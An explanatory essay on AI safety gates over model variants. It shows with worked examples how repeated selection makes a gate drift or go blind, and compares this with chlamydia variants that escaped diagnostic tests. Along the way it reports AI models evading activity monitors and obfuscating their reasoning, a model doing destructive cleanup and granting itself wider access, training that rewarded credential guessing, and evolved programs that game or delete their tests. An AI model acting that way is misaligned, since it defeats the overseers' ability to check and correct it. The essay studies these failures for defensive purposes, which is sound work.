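# Safety gates that change the population they judge: when they settle, drift or go blind

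## What a safety gate over model variants is, and how its approvals feed back

A safety gate is a classifier with a threshold that accepts or rejects candidate versions of an AI model, called variants. A variant may be a checkpoint (a copy of the model's weights saved partway through training), a fine-tune, or a change that an AI agent proposes to its own code or instructions. The classifier may be a trained neural network, a set of tests with a pass mark, or a group of people who read test results and decide. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) points out that an automated gate must finish and give an answer, while the property it is meant to check depends on program behavior that may have no bound. In practice a gate works from a sample of behavior, and some of its decisions are wrong.

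A gate over model variants affects which candidates it will judge next, because they descend from the ones it accepted. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) includes this feedback in its problem statement, where deploying an edit changes the distribution on which the test judges that edit. An error rate measured before the first approval may therefore be wrong by the tenth.

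### One round

A round begins when a training run, an engineer or the model itself proposes variants of a parent model. The gate gives each variant a score, for instance an estimated probability of unsafe behavior, and compares it with a threshold. It keeps the variants on the acceptable side and discards the rest. The next round's variants come from these survivors.

Scrivens (2026), in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, writes the same loop in symbols. At step *n*, a system with parameters θ proposes a mutation θₙ, and a gate gₙ maps it to "accept" or "reject". A separate function, the safety oracle, gives the true answer. The gate exists because the oracle takes a lot of work to run. In Scrivens's simplest test system, a simulated robot steers around three circular obstacles, and the oracle checks a controller by running 15 trajectories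 of 200 steps each and testing whether the robot's center ever enters an obstacle. A large language model has no such oracle, and the true answer becomes known late, through use, or not at all.

Some gates hold every variant to a fixed standard, while others compare a child variant with its parent. *Masked Erosion* (So, Liu and Long, 2026) tests the second kind on harnesses, meaning the prompts, notes and tool rules wrapped around a fixed model. The gate runs parent and child once each on the same fresh batch, normally 40 tasks. Each task has a one-in-ten chance of containing a trap, such as another user's working password, so a batch holds about four traps on average. The simplest rule accepts a child that solves more tasks than its parent. A stricter rule also rejects the child if it does harm that the parent avoided on the traps the gate audits.

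A comparative gate has no fixed standard, since every accepted child becomes the parent for the next comparison. Each generation can be slightly less safe than the one before and still pass, because the batch is too small to show the difference.

### The two-by-two table

Suppose 1,000 variants come up for judgment and 100 of them are unsafe. The numbers are invented.

| | Truly safe | Truly unsafe | Total |
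|---|---|---|---|
| Gate accepts | 855 | 23 | 878 |
| Gate rejects | 45 | 77 | 122 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of candidates that are unsafe, 10% in the table. The pass rate is the share of all candidates that the gate accepts, 87.8%. The catch rate is the share of unsafe candidates that it rejects, 77%. Each of the 23 unsafe variants that got through is a false accept. If *b* is the base rate, *c* the catch rate and *a* the share of safe variants that the gate accepts (95%), then

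pass rate = (1 − b) × a + b × (1 − c) = 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.23 = 0.878.

An operator can read the right-hand column of the table from the logs. Filling in the other two columns requires knowing which variants are truly unsafe, and the operator can infer little about that from the pass rate alone. For example, if a gate faces 50 unsafe variants instead of 100, catches only 27 of them and accepts 855 of the 950 safe ones, its pass rate is still 87.8%, but its catch rate is 54%.

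The base rate of unsafe variants differs widely between settings. Scrivens makes variants of the robot controller by adding random noise to its parameters. Only about 19% of the mutations of a safe controller remain safe, so the base rate is near 81%. It is presumably much lower for a developer who fine-tunes a model with some care.

In medicine, "sensitivity" and "true positive rate" both mean the catch rate, but they have other meanings in this literature. In the theory of retraining, sensitivity is how far a population moves when the model that judges it changes. Scrivens's true positive rate is the share of *safe* variants that the gate accepts, which is 95% in the table.

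Now suppose that 20 of the 100 unsafe variants share a flaw that the gate's tests never touch. The gate accepts 19 of them, the same 95% as for safe variants, but only four of the other 80. These 20 variants form a blind spot, which is a kind of unsafe variant that the gate accepts about as often as safe ones. The overall catch rate of 77% averages a 5% catch rate in the blind spot with a 95% catch rate for the other unsafe variants, and 19 of the 23 false accepts come from the blind spot.

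The AI developer Anthropic's September 2026 system card (the document of test results that accompanies a release) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 identifies possible blind spots in the company's automated behavioral audit. The audit has thin coverage of scenarios with several agents and of very long tasks, so it could miss a flaw that appears only in those settings.

The table also depends on how one defines its columns. For example, So and colleagues call a harness protected if it causes harm on at most 5% of the trap tasks, and they attach that verdict to a particular model and pool of tasks. The same harness around another model may belong in the other column. Anyone auditing a gate has to define "unsafe", and the conditions of use it refers to, before counting anything.

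### Gates in use, and what passes from round to round

Self-improving agents show the loop most clearly. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts with one coding agent, a program built around a language model whose weights stay fixed. In each of 80 iterations, the system picks a parent, favoring agents that score well on coding benchmarks and have few children so far. The parent analyzes the logs of its own benchmark runs, proposes a feature and writes it into its own code, which the child inherits. The system keeps the child only if it compiles and can still edit a codebase.

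That gate tests whether an agent works, not whether it is safe, and most of the selection happens afterward, when the system chooses parents by score. Every agent in the archive keeps some chance of becoming a parent, so an early survivor can have new descendants dozens of iterations later. The loops that So and colleagues run have no such archive, and an accepted child replaces its parent. If a safeguard disappears from the text, all later versions lack it unless an edit restores it.

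Rejection need not be final either. In *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, a rejected harness that produced a strong piece of code can go back in the queue for a later round, up to a fixed number of retries. Retries give an unsafe variant more chances to pass a safety gate. If the gate catches a given unsafe variant 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it will catch that variant on all of three attempts only 73% of the time.

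Checkpoint selection is an older and much more common practice. A developer saves copies of a model during training, tests them on held-out data, and continues from the best. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) counts this sequential, validation-driven choice as a constrained form of self-modification. The developer usually fixes the family of candidates in advance, unlike an agent that can keep expanding the set of changes available to it. When training resumes from the chosen checkpoint, the next candidates inherit its weights, along with any properties the validation test didn't measure.

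Pre-release assessments fit the pattern more loosely. Anthropic tests many snapshots of a model during training, then judges the level of risk from the release candidate and the trend across earlier snapshots. The decision doesn't depend on one number crossing one threshold, but it still determines which models are released. A model can also get a limited release. In April 2026 Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview from general release, gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity, and said that the findings would inform the release of later models and their safeguards.

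A new model can inherit data and training environments from earlier work even if it doesn't start from the last release's weights. The training data for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 included synthetic text from other models. Training environments are the simulated tasks on which a model practices for reward. Anthropic found that some of these had rewarded guessing login credentials, and it removed them from future runs. The assessment also builds on earlier versions. After trouble with the 5.1 models, Anthropic added new measures to its automated audit, so the next candidates will face a somewhat different gate.

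The settings also differ in pace. Scrivens's loop runs for 500 iterations on a computer, whereas a frontier developer takes weeks or months to complete one round of release. In an automated loop, a harmful trend can go far before anyone looks. Releases are slow enough for people to look, but they provide only a handful of data points, so it is hard to tell a trend from noise. Some gates avoid statistical judgment altogether by requiring each change to pass a machine-checkable suite written in advance, as Soni (2026) proposes in *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*.

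### How an approval changes later candidates

A gate selects survivors by removing some kinds of variant more often than others, and the survivors have descendants. This happens even if the variants never detect the gate or respond to it. Selection depends on heredity, so it shifts the next round only to the extent that children resemble their parents in the relevant trait. A bug in an agent's code passes to its children almost perfectly. A bad behavior in one released model may or may not appear in the next, depending on how much data and how many training environments the two share.

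Adjustment to the gate is a different process, because it produces variants that would not have existed without the gate. If a developer uses the gate's score as a training reward, the model learns whatever lowers the measured risk, which can include hiding the behavior. Developers can get a similar result without such training by trying one fix after another and keeping whichever improves the test result. Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on Mythos Preview calls this overfitting "Goodharting", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. The company states that it does not train directly against its training monitors, alignment audits or deployment monitors, but that their findings inform training indirectly. When a monitor detects a problem, staff build a small separate evaluation that recreates it, test remedies on that evaluation rather than on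 the monitor, and take the training data for the remedy from a third source.

How well that separation holds is an empirical question, but the concern behind it already arises in practice. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that when the company put a new monitoring classifier into its riskier training environments, it modified the classifier to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it.

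Approvals also make the gate's labels one-sided. An operator learns how a variant behaves in real use only by deploying it, so true outcomes accumulate for accepted variants and stay missing for rejected ones. For example, Anthropic writes that it did not know how much risk Mythos Preview posed when it first chose to deploy the model internally. The most concerning early behavior came to light in complex internal work, not in the evaluation suite. Anthropic then added training environments that penalize such behavior, including destructive cleanup and the model giving itself wider access than it should have. The approval thus produced knowledge that went into the model's later training. Had Anthropic rejected the model at that stage, it would not have gained that knowledge, and nobody would have found out whether the rejection was a mistake.

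When models are trained on approved output, a gate can influence later models even if the variants that wrote the output don't survive. Anthropic uses its monitoring tools to filter the data for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses, so the next model copies the behavior that passes the filter. Early in its training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts of earlier models, which had learned in a similar way from still earlier ones. The chain reaches back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their written reasoning. Anthropic describes this as the main indirect incentive it knows of that affects how Mythos Preview's reasoning appears. A training pressure may therefore still affect models several generations after developers stop applying it.

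### Settling, drift and going blind

Over many rounds these processes can lead to three outcomes, which are not all mutually exclusive. A gate settles if the safety of the variants it accepts, and the rate at which it catches unsafe ones, stop changing apart from noise. Settling implies nothing about the level, and a gate can settle at a poor one. Drift is a continuing change in the true safety of accepted variants, with no settling point. It can run toward more safety as well as less, though even a welcome drift means that last quarter's audit describes a population that no longer exists. (So and colleagues borrow "drift" from population genetics for something else, the acceptance of nearly neutral changes by chance.)

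A gate goes blind when its catch rate falls over rounds because the remaining unsafe variants lie mostly in its blind spot. This can happen while the gate's code, threshold and verdict on any given variant all stay the same, since only the mix of unsafe variants has to change. A gate that has gone blind may then settle at a low, steady catch rate.

A gate that nobody retrains keeps the same parameters whatever happens to the population, so a stable gate doesn't imply that what it lets through is stable. The same is true, less obviously, of a gate that stops changing under retraining. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, use a distribution map to describe which population results when a given model is in use. A gate is performatively stable if retraining on the population it produces would leave it unchanged. They compare such a point to an echo chamber, because the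 data that the model generates never contradict it, even where a better model exists. If false accepts from the blind spot enter the training data with the label "safe", each retraining can return the same gate, and the unsafe variants behind those labels continue to produce descendants.

The basic distribution map also has no memory, so the same gate yields the same population whenever it is deployed. But when new variants descend from approved ones, the population depends on the gate's earlier decisions. A threshold applied to fresh candidates in round one is applied in round ten to the descendants of variants approved in the previous nine rounds. To know how well the gate works by then, an operator has to measure its catch rate again, on unsafe variants identified by some means other than the gate.

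## Work out what a fixed gate does to the population over several rounds

A fixed gate is one that nobody retrains. Its effect is easiest to work out when a developer starts every candidate from scratch, so the gate's decisions don't affect the next candidate.

### Fresh candidates

Suppose the developer has a long list of ideas for training a safe model, and 10% of them work. A test gives the right answer 90% of the time, for safe and unsafe models alike. The developer picks an idea at random, trains a model and runs the test. If the model fails, the developer throws it away and picks another idea.

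Out of 1,000 models trained this way, 100 are safe and 90 of those pass. The other 900 are unsafe, and 90 of those pass too. A model that passes is therefore safe with a probability of 50%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer in the form of odds:

odds of safe after passing = odds before × (chance that a safe model passes ÷ chance that an unsafe model passes) = 1/9 × 0.9/0.1 = 1.

The fraction in parentheses is the likelihood ratio, which is 9 here. Its denominator is one minus the catch rate. The pass rate is 18%, so one pass takes between five and six training runs on average.

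Retrying doesn't change the 50% figure. A discarded model doesn't affect the next one, so the first model to pass is a random draw from all the models that would pass.

Now suppose the developer instead adds a penalty for failing the test to the training objective. Suppose also that the test is easy to fool, meaning that a small change to the weights can make any failing unsafe model pass while it stays unsafe. Training tends to find small changes that lower the penalty, so nearly every model then passes, safe or not. The likelihood ratio falls to about 1, and the chance that a passing model is safe returns to the base rate of 10%. This second result rests on a guess about how training behaves, whereas the 50% follows from the setup. If the smallest change that made a failing model pass also made it safe, training against the test would help.

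The evidence on training against monitors is mixed. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) summarizes earlier experiments in which language models learned to evade monitors of their internal activity, and others in which penalizing written plans to cheat led to obfuscated reasoning. Deception probes used directly in training caused a similar problem, but a heavy enough penalty, or a tight enough limit on how far the model could move from its starting point, prevented it.

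Their own experiments use a lie detector less directly, to decide who labels the training data. A cheap labeler judges the answers that the detector passes, and an expensive one judges those it flags. In the simulated labels, a lie that the detector missed beat the truthful answer about 73% of the time, while a flagged lie won only about 12% of the time. With the detector set to catch 99% of lies, undetected lies made up 34% of answers from a trained model with 1 billion parameters and 14% from one with 405 billion. Half the answers in the original pairs were lies, so discarding the flagged answers would have left about 1% lies among the rest, provided the detector flagged few truthful answers. The labels don't explain the whole gap, since the models could lie before this training began, but a detector's miss rate is a poor guide to how often the trained model will lie undetected.

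### How far to trust the 50%

The calculation depends heavily on the base rate. If only 1% of candidate models are safe, and safe models are twice as likely to pass as unsafe ones, about 2% of passing models are safe. Several weak tests can make up for a low base rate if their errors are independent, because their likelihood ratios multiply. Passing seven such tests would raise the probability that a model is safe above 50%. Passing two independent tests with a likelihood ratio of 9 each would raise it to 45%.

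It is also doubtful that the training ideas are independent, since they come from the same research community and often the same people. They may mostly succeed or mostly fail together. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the problem is easy, so that half the ideas work, and an 80% chance that it is hard, so that none do. The average success rate is still 10%, and a model that passes on the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being safe. But a developer who keeps trying will eventually get a pass in the hard case as well, and that pass will be false. The model that finally passes is safe only 18% of the time (a 20% chance that the problem is easy, times a 90% chance that a pass is then correct). If the first five attempts fail, a model that passes on the sixth has only about a 6% chance of being safe. Anyone judging a model that passed therefore needs to know how many failed before it.

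In practice, developers usually let earlier scores guide what they try next rather than choosing at random, which is partway between filtering and training against the test. Ordinary checkpoint selection is somewhat reassuring, because it overfits to validation data much less than training overfits to training data. Developers can also measure the overfitting by testing the chosen model on fresh labeled examples.

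That last check is missing for deception. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that researchers currently have no way to test whether a detector works on strategic deception. Detectors trained on simpler lies may still generalize well, but until someone shows that they do, a figure like "right 90% of the time" is an assumption and a weak basis for a costly decision such as pausing a deployment.

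Error rates measured on one population may also not hold for another. *Did you lie?* (2026) compares lie detectors on models prompted to deceive and on "model organisms", which are models trained to misbehave. Every detector except those that use a language model as judge did much worse on the trained models. In one testbed, one of the detectors that did worse, DYL, had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on deceptive and on honest cases) of 0.85 when prompts alone produced the behavior. It did worse on models trained to show that behavior, which suggests that the training caused the drop.

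### When training on the test may still pay

The odds that a passing model is safe are the base odds times the likelihood ratio, and training on the test can change both. In the example, filtering alone gives even odds. If training on the test cuts the likelihood ratio from 9 to 3, it has to raise the share of safe models from 10% to more than 25% to give better odds than filtering alone. If it cuts the ratio to 1, which makes the test worthless, the share has to rise above 50%.

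Such a rise is most plausible early in training, when a model can't yet subvert the test and its values have not settled. Pressure to look safe may then make the model safer, whereas late in training it may only teach a more capable model to pass the test. A developer who can afford only one training run can't filter, and should care mostly about the chance that the first model is safe.

Some tests make filtering harmful. A test that counts the mistakes a model reports could fail safe models that report small errors and pass unsafe models that report none. If safe models are then less likely to pass than unsafe ones, the likelihood ratio is below 1, and the developer would do better to accept the first model without testing it.

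The main reason to keep some tests out of training is that a test used in training provides little evidence of whether the training worked. A developer with several tests whose errors are only weakly related could train on a few and reserve the rest for the gate. The reserved tests would still lose some value to the extent that they resemble the training tests.

### When survivors seed the next round

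The mix of candidates stays the same from round to round if they are fresh each time, but changes if they descend from survivors. Suppose there are 1,000 variants, of which 600 are safe, 360 are unsafe in ways the gate usually detects, and 40 are unsafe but in the gate's blind spot. The gate has a 95% chance of accepting a safe variant or one in the blind spot, and a 10% chance of accepting a detectably unsafe one.

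In the first round, 644 variants pass, of which 570 are safe, 36 are detectably unsafe and 38 are from the blind spot. The gate rejects 326 of the 400 unsafe variants, a catch rate of 82%. The survivors then produce exact copies of themselves, in equal numbers on average, until there are 1,000 candidates again, and these go through the same gate.

| Round | Safe | Detectably unsafe | Blind spot | Pass rate | Catch rate |
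|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 36% | 4% | 64% | 82% |
| 2 | 89% | 5.6% | 5.9% | 90% | 46% |
| 3 | 93% | 0.6% | 6.2% | 94% | 13% |
| 4 | 94% | 0.07% | 6.2% | 95% | 6% |

After *n* rounds, each kind's share is proportional to its starting share times its pass chance to the power *n*. The ratio of detectably unsafe to blind-spot variants starts at 9:1 and shrinks by a factor of 9.5 (0.95 ÷ 0.10) each round. The ratio of blind-spot to safe variants stays at 1:15, because the gate accepts both equally often. In the long run, 1 candidate in 16 is unsafe, the pass rate is 95% and the catch rate is 5%.

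The gate cut the unsafe share from 40% to about 6%, mostly in the first round. It also went blind, because by round four hardly any unsafe variants that it could detect were left. This happened even though no variant adapted to the gate and nobody retrained it. Diagnostic tests can change a population of infections in the same way, by removing the strains they detect.

An operator who measured a catch rate of 82% in round one and still relied on it in round four would underestimate the unsafe share of accepted candidates by a factor of nearly five. With 6.3% of candidates unsafe, the operator would expect about 1.3% of those accepted to be unsafe, but the true figure is 6.3%.

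The pass rate doesn't reveal the problem either. Suppose the blind spot were empty, with 60% of the first candidates safe and 40% detectably unsafe. The pass rate over four rounds would be 61%, 89%, 94% and 95%, almost the same as in the table, but the catch rate would stay at 90% and nearly all the accepted variants would be safe by the end.

The example assumes that each copy has an independent chance of passing, as it might if the gate drew new test cases every round. If the gate instead always returned the same verdict on the same variant, every survivor's copy would pass in round two. The catch rate would drop from 82% to zero, and the unsafe share would stay at 11.5%. Repeated testing removes more unsafe variants only if the later tests provide new information.

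### New variation and unequal reproduction

Real variants are rarely exact copies. Suppose 10% of the candidates in every round are drawn from the original mix, while the rest descend from survivors. Unsafe variants that the gate can detect then keep arriving, and the catch rate settles at about 39% instead of 5%. But 6.7% of the accepted variants are unsafe, slightly more than the 6.3% without fresh arrivals. The catch rate is higher because of the steady supply of easy cases, and it doesn't show that the accepted variants are safer.

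Survivors may also differ in how many descendants they leave. An agent that guesses a password instead of asking for one may finish more tasks, and a system that picks parents by task score, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does, will then choose it more often. If each blind-spot variant leaves 10% more descendants than a safe one, the ratio between the two kinds grows by a factor of 1.1 per round. Starting from 1:15, they reach parity after

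ln 15 ÷ ln 1.1 ≈ 28 rounds.

At that point half the candidates are unsafe. From round four until then, the pass rate stays at about 95% and the catch rate at about 5%, so neither rate reflects the growing share of unsafe candidates. After this gate goes blind, it lets the population drift toward being less safe.

A 2% advantage needs about 137 rounds and a 1% advantage about 272, both well within the 500 iterations of Scrivens's automated loop. A developer who completes one round a month would need more than two years even with the 10% advantage, and would probably change the gate before then.

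The gate itself can create the advantage. If it accepts 95% of blind-spot variants but only 86% of safe ones, perhaps because safe variants more often report their own errors, the effect is the same as giving blind-spot variants 10% more descendants. If the flaw instead leaves a variant with 10% fewer descendants, the blind-spot share falls to about a tenth of its level in 22 rounds, even if the gate never detects a blind-spot variant. Whether the share rises or falls therefore depends on whether the flaw helps or hurts the variant in everything else the developer selects for.

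### A simulation with many flaws per model

In the three-type example, every variant is either safe or unsafe. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) instead gives each simulated model a collection of "beliefs", which can be good or bad independently of one another. Every belief has a true value, which is its actual effect on the world, and an alignment signal, which is how good it looks on a test. A belief is deceptive if its true value is negative but its signal is positive.

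*Evolution of Alignment and Values*, Eicher's earlier write-up of the work, lists typical settings of 300 models over 100 generations, each with 50 beliefs drawn from a pool of 3,000. A test has 75 or 100 questions, and in the basic version each question activates a random tenth of the beliefs. A model's fitness is the average signal of its activated beliefs. Its chance of becoming a parent rises with its fitness, with no pass mark, and a parameter β sets how steeply. True value affects survival only through its correlation with the signal, ρ.

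The simulation has five levels, each adding to the one before. The first two draw value and signal from a two-dimensional bell curve, so that the expected share of deceptive beliefs at the start is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ) / 2π.

This is 25% when value and signal are unrelated, about 10% at ρ = 0.8, and zero when they match perfectly. The formula also implies that at ρ = 0.8, about a fifth of the beliefs that look good are harmful.

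Selection behaves much as the simpler arithmetic suggests. With ρ at zero, deceptive beliefs rose from an expected 25% to 34.7% on average, because selection removed beliefs with a bad signal, and the signal gave no information about which of the rest did harm. With ρ at 1, deceptive beliefs stayed at zero. Average true value was −0.028 with ρ at zero and 0.398 with ρ at 1, but fitness stayed between 0.39 and 0.43, so the final models scored nearly the same whether the test was good or worthless. Stronger selection sped up the process but changed the end point little.

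The third level replaces the bell curve with three clusters of beliefs, which Eicher calls benign, neutral and deceptive. The deceptive cluster has as strong a signal as the benign one, so it is a blind spot. Eicher reports a "troubling result", that a deceptive cluster with a share of only 0.1 leads to a final deceptive ratio of 0.318. The 0.1 is the share of beliefs drawn from the deceptive cluster, but the final ratio includes every belief with negative value and positive signal, whichever cluster it came from.

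The clusters overlap, so some beliefs outside the deceptive cluster also count as deceptive. In the settings listed in *Evolution of Alignment and Values*, values have a standard deviation of 0.5 around each cluster's center, and signals have one of 0.3. With those spreads, about 8% of benign beliefs, 31% of neutral ones and 91% of those in the deceptive cluster meet the definition of deceptive. When the deceptive cluster's share is 0.1, the starting ratio of deceptive beliefs, measured the same way as the final one, is between 0.27 and 0.30, depending on how the program rescales the other two clusters. The final ratio is 0.318, and the increase is smaller than the standard deviation between runs, which was 0.063. When the cluster's share is 0.5, the starting ratio is between 0.52 and 0.55 and the final one is 0.553. If the published simulations used the same settings, selection failed to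 remove deceptive beliefs but hardly multiplied them, which fits a blind spot that gives them no reproductive advantage.

Mutation, added at the fourth level, makes a larger difference. It occasionally changes a child's beliefs into others from the pool, so selection keeps getting new material. Under the strongest selection tested, average fitness reached 0.962, against 0.698 without mutation. Average true value was slightly lower under strong selection than under weak (−0.083 against −0.058), so test scores rose by 38% while the models became no better. Letting questions activate similar beliefs together raised fitness further, to 0.992. Eicher compares this to genetic linkage, in which a trait spreads because it is inherited with another that selection favors.

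The last level tests remedies. Adding questions aimed at common deceptive beliefs left fitness about the same and lowered true value by 0.060. Improving the evaluator over time, so that signals tracked true value more closely, cut the deceptive ratio by 0.044 but also lowered fitness by 0.101. True value rose by 0.048, just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons. Combining both measures with mutation raised true value by 0.122 and cut the deceptive ratio by 0.087.

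The reported results show that this combination significantly improved two of the three outcomes, although Eicher concludes that it alone significantly improved all three. The exception is fitness, which changed by −0.006 (p = 0.554). Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large more than half the time. Holding fitness steady while true value rises is still a good outcome.

The combination also had stronger settings than the individual measures. Its evaluator had a target correlation of 0.95 instead of 0.9, the questions and evaluator updated more often, and beliefs were activated under a different scheme. Some of its advantage may come from these differences rather than from combining the measures, and Eicher didn't test the measures in pairs. There is better support for the conclusion that adding questions helps little if the signal they rely on remains misleading.

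It is uncertain how much of this carries over to real models, since their behavior doesn't divide into separate beliefs with fixed values. *Value Dynamics* offers some support from a language model trained on answers chosen by a judge. It reports that the spread of candidate answers and the judge's correlation with the value under study, both measured in the first round, predicted where that value ended up.

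### A blind spot that selection produced

In the worked example the blind spot exists from the start, but mutation and selection can also produce one. The biologist Charles Ofria found this with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and compete inside a computer. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers, tells the story.

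Ofria was studying how organisms cope with high mutation rates and wanted to stop them from evolving to replicate faster, so he built what amounts to a gate. At every mutation, the system stopped and ran the new organism by itself in a test environment to see how fast it copied itself. It then deleted any mutant that was quicker than its parent.

Replication rates held steady at first, then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and some organisms had evolved code that halted replication when those inputs appeared. They seemed not to replicate at all in the test, but in the normal environment they replicated faster than their ancestors. Lehman and colleagues call this "playing dead". The organisms did not need to understand the test, because random mutations that happened to make replication depend on the inputs survived the gate, along with any speed improvements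 in the same organisms.

Ofria then gave the test environment the same random distribution of inputs as the normal one. This helped, but replication rates continued to rise. Organisms can replicate faster by performing certain tasks, and some now performed them only some of the time. An organism that did a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. Once it was in the main population, about half of its copies would perform the task and replicate faster. The gate sampled each mutant's behavior only once, so a variant that was only sometimes fast could pass by luck and then spread.

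Another case in the collection shows that candidates can damage the gate. GenProg evolved repairs for faulty programs and scored them by comparing their output with correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files when it ran. With nothing left to compare against, the scoring function gave a perfect score to that candidate and all the others. A gate that shares a computer with its candidates may not stay fixed even if no person changes it.

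Lehman and colleagues picked 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions because they were surprising, so the collection can't show how often such things happen. It does show that a blind spot can appear without any intention to deceive, which makes it harder to tell whether candidates are adapting to a gate on purpose. Ofria eventually fixed the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage in the main population, rather than relying on the isolated test. He eliminated any organism that would otherwise have out-replicated its ancestors there.

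## What happened when medical tests decided which infections survived

Doctors create a similar loop when they treat only patients who test positive. Treatment clears the infections that the test detects, while the others persist and can spread. If a strain has an inherited trait that makes the test miss it, that strain has an advantage wherever the test guides treatment, and later patients are more likely to carry it.

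In the terms used for AI models, the test is the gate, an infection is an unsafe variant, and a positive result is a rejection, because the treatment that follows stops the infection from spreading. The comparison is looser for healthy people, who stand in for safe variants but don't reproduce in competition with the infections. The competition is between strains the test detects and strains it misses.

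### Chlamydia in Sweden

Rantakokko-Jalava, Hokynar and colleagues (2019), in *Chlamydia trachomatis samples testing falsely negative in the Aptima Combo 2 test*, describe how the Swedish case was discovered. In late 2006, investigators looked into an unexpected 25% drop in chlamydia cases in Halland, on the west coast, and found that testing was missing some infections. A variant of the bacterium had lost 377 bases, or letters of genetic code, from its plasmid, a small ring of DNA separate from the chromosome. The Abbott and Roche tests worked by copying a stretch of DNA that the variant had lost, so they gave a negative result. A third test, from Becton Dickinson (BD), used a different stretch of the same plasmid and still detected the variant.

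Swedish counties had chosen their tests before anyone knew of the variant, which created a natural experiment. *Emergence and Spread of Chlamydia trachomatis Variant, Sweden* (Herrmann, Törner and colleagues, 2008) compared the share of positive tests in the two groups of counties. It used only the first six months of each year because some counties changed tests in late 2006. One county used both kinds of test and appears in both rows.

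| Test in use | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbott or Roche (14 counties) | 7.8% | 7.5% | 6.7% |
| BD (8 counties) | 7.9% | 7.8% | 7.8% |

The figures in the first row could reflect either a real decline in chlamydia or a test that had begun to miss cases. But a national change in sexual behavior, or in who came for testing, should have affected both groups of counties, and the BD counties saw no fall. After adjusting for earlier differences between the groups and for differences in testing between counties, Herrmann and colleagues estimated a relative gap of 9.5% in 2006 (95% confidence interval 4.7% to 14.1%).

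They also analyzed samples from 12 counties with methods that could detect the variant. It made up 20% to 64% of chlamydia cases in the eight counties that had used Abbott or Roche tests, and 7% to 19% in the four that used BD. In the county where it reached 64%, the old tests could have caught at most 36% of infections.

Positive results fell by only about 14% between 2004 and 2006, much less than these shares might suggest. The samples came from a few months later, when the variant may have spread further. Untreated infections also spread to more people, and a test that catches a smaller share of a larger number of infections can return almost as many positives as before. For the same reason, a safety gate can reject almost as many variants as before while its catch rate falls.

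Herrmann and colleagues cite an estimate that about 8,000 cases went undetected in 2006. After laboratories changed their methods, reported cases rose from 32,555 in 2006 to 47,099 in 2007, according to *Repeat infection with Chlamydia trachomatis*, a study of patients at a Stockholm clinic. The study describes the jump as a catch-up effect, but cases had been rising since the late 1990s, so some of the increase would probably have happened anyway.

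The variant also reached counties whose test could detect it, presumably because people travel and have partners elsewhere. In four BD counties it accounted for 19% of cases at youth clinics and 15% at venereal disease clinics, but 8% or 9% at gynecology, antenatal and general practices. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that patients at youth and venereal disease clinics change partners more often.

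The genetic evidence points to a single recent origin. All 48 samples from Sweden, Norway, Ireland and France were identical across five genes, and 46 were also identical in a sixth. The other two came from a couple and differed from the rest by one base.

The fall in positive results is strong evidence that the tests were missing the variant, but weaker evidence of how much they helped it spread. In Dalarna, the county with the highest share, the variant made up as much as 78% of cases in some places. All strains of genotype E, the family it belongs to, together account for only about 40% of cases in heterosexual populations elsewhere. Herrmann and colleagues therefore doubt that missed diagnoses fully explain the variant's spread. It may have been in Dalarna longer than in other counties, or it may have had some other advantage. Chance could also have contributed to the difference between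 the two groups of counties. Two-thirds of counties used the Abbott or Roche tests, so a new variant would probably have arisen in one of those counties, and it would tend to be most common near its origin.

### A different test, a different escape

In February 2019 a patient in Turku, Finland, tested positive for chlamydia on a panel that checks for several infections. A swab taken the same day was negative on Aptima Combo 2, the laboratory's usual chlamydia test, as two samples had been in January. A partner of the patient had tested positive on an Abbott test in another part of the country.

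Rantakokko-Jalava and colleagues sequenced ten samples that Aptima Combo 2 had failed to identify as positive. All had the same single changed base in the gene for 23S ribosomal RNA, the molecule the test targets. A sister test that targets 16S ribosomal RNA detected these infections clearly. *Finnish new variant of Chlamydia trachomatis escaping detection* (Unemo, Hansen and colleagues, 2019) reports that further work confirmed that the changed base caused the test to fail.

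In three weeks of retesting around Turku in March, Aptima Combo 2 missed about 10% of chlamydia cases, not counting patients the clinic had called back after suspicious results. A fall in the share of positive tests had exposed the Swedish variant, but there was no such fall this time. The discovery depended on a second test and a trainee microbiologist who noticed the mismatch.

The missed infections mostly gave raw readings between 20 and 84, whereas most negative samples read below 10 and a positive result normally required at least 100. When the Turku laboratory retested 15 samples in that range, 13 were positive. In Örebro, Sweden, readings between 20 and 99 also became more common, rising from less than 1% of negative and equivocal samples to between 1.3% and 2.9% from October 2018. But of 70 such samples that the laboratory retested the next spring, only two contained the variant.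 A rise in readings just below the threshold is a reason to retest, but it doesn't show how many infections the test is missing.

Nobody has shown that the test helped the Finnish variant spread, and the variant may have existed at low levels for some time. Unemo and colleagues still suggest that such escapes may be "inevitable consequences" of frequent testing and continuing evolution. They recommend considering two genetic targets in every test of this kind, and keeping or retesting 1% to 5% of negative and equivocal samples each year as an audit.

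### Malaria parasites without the protein

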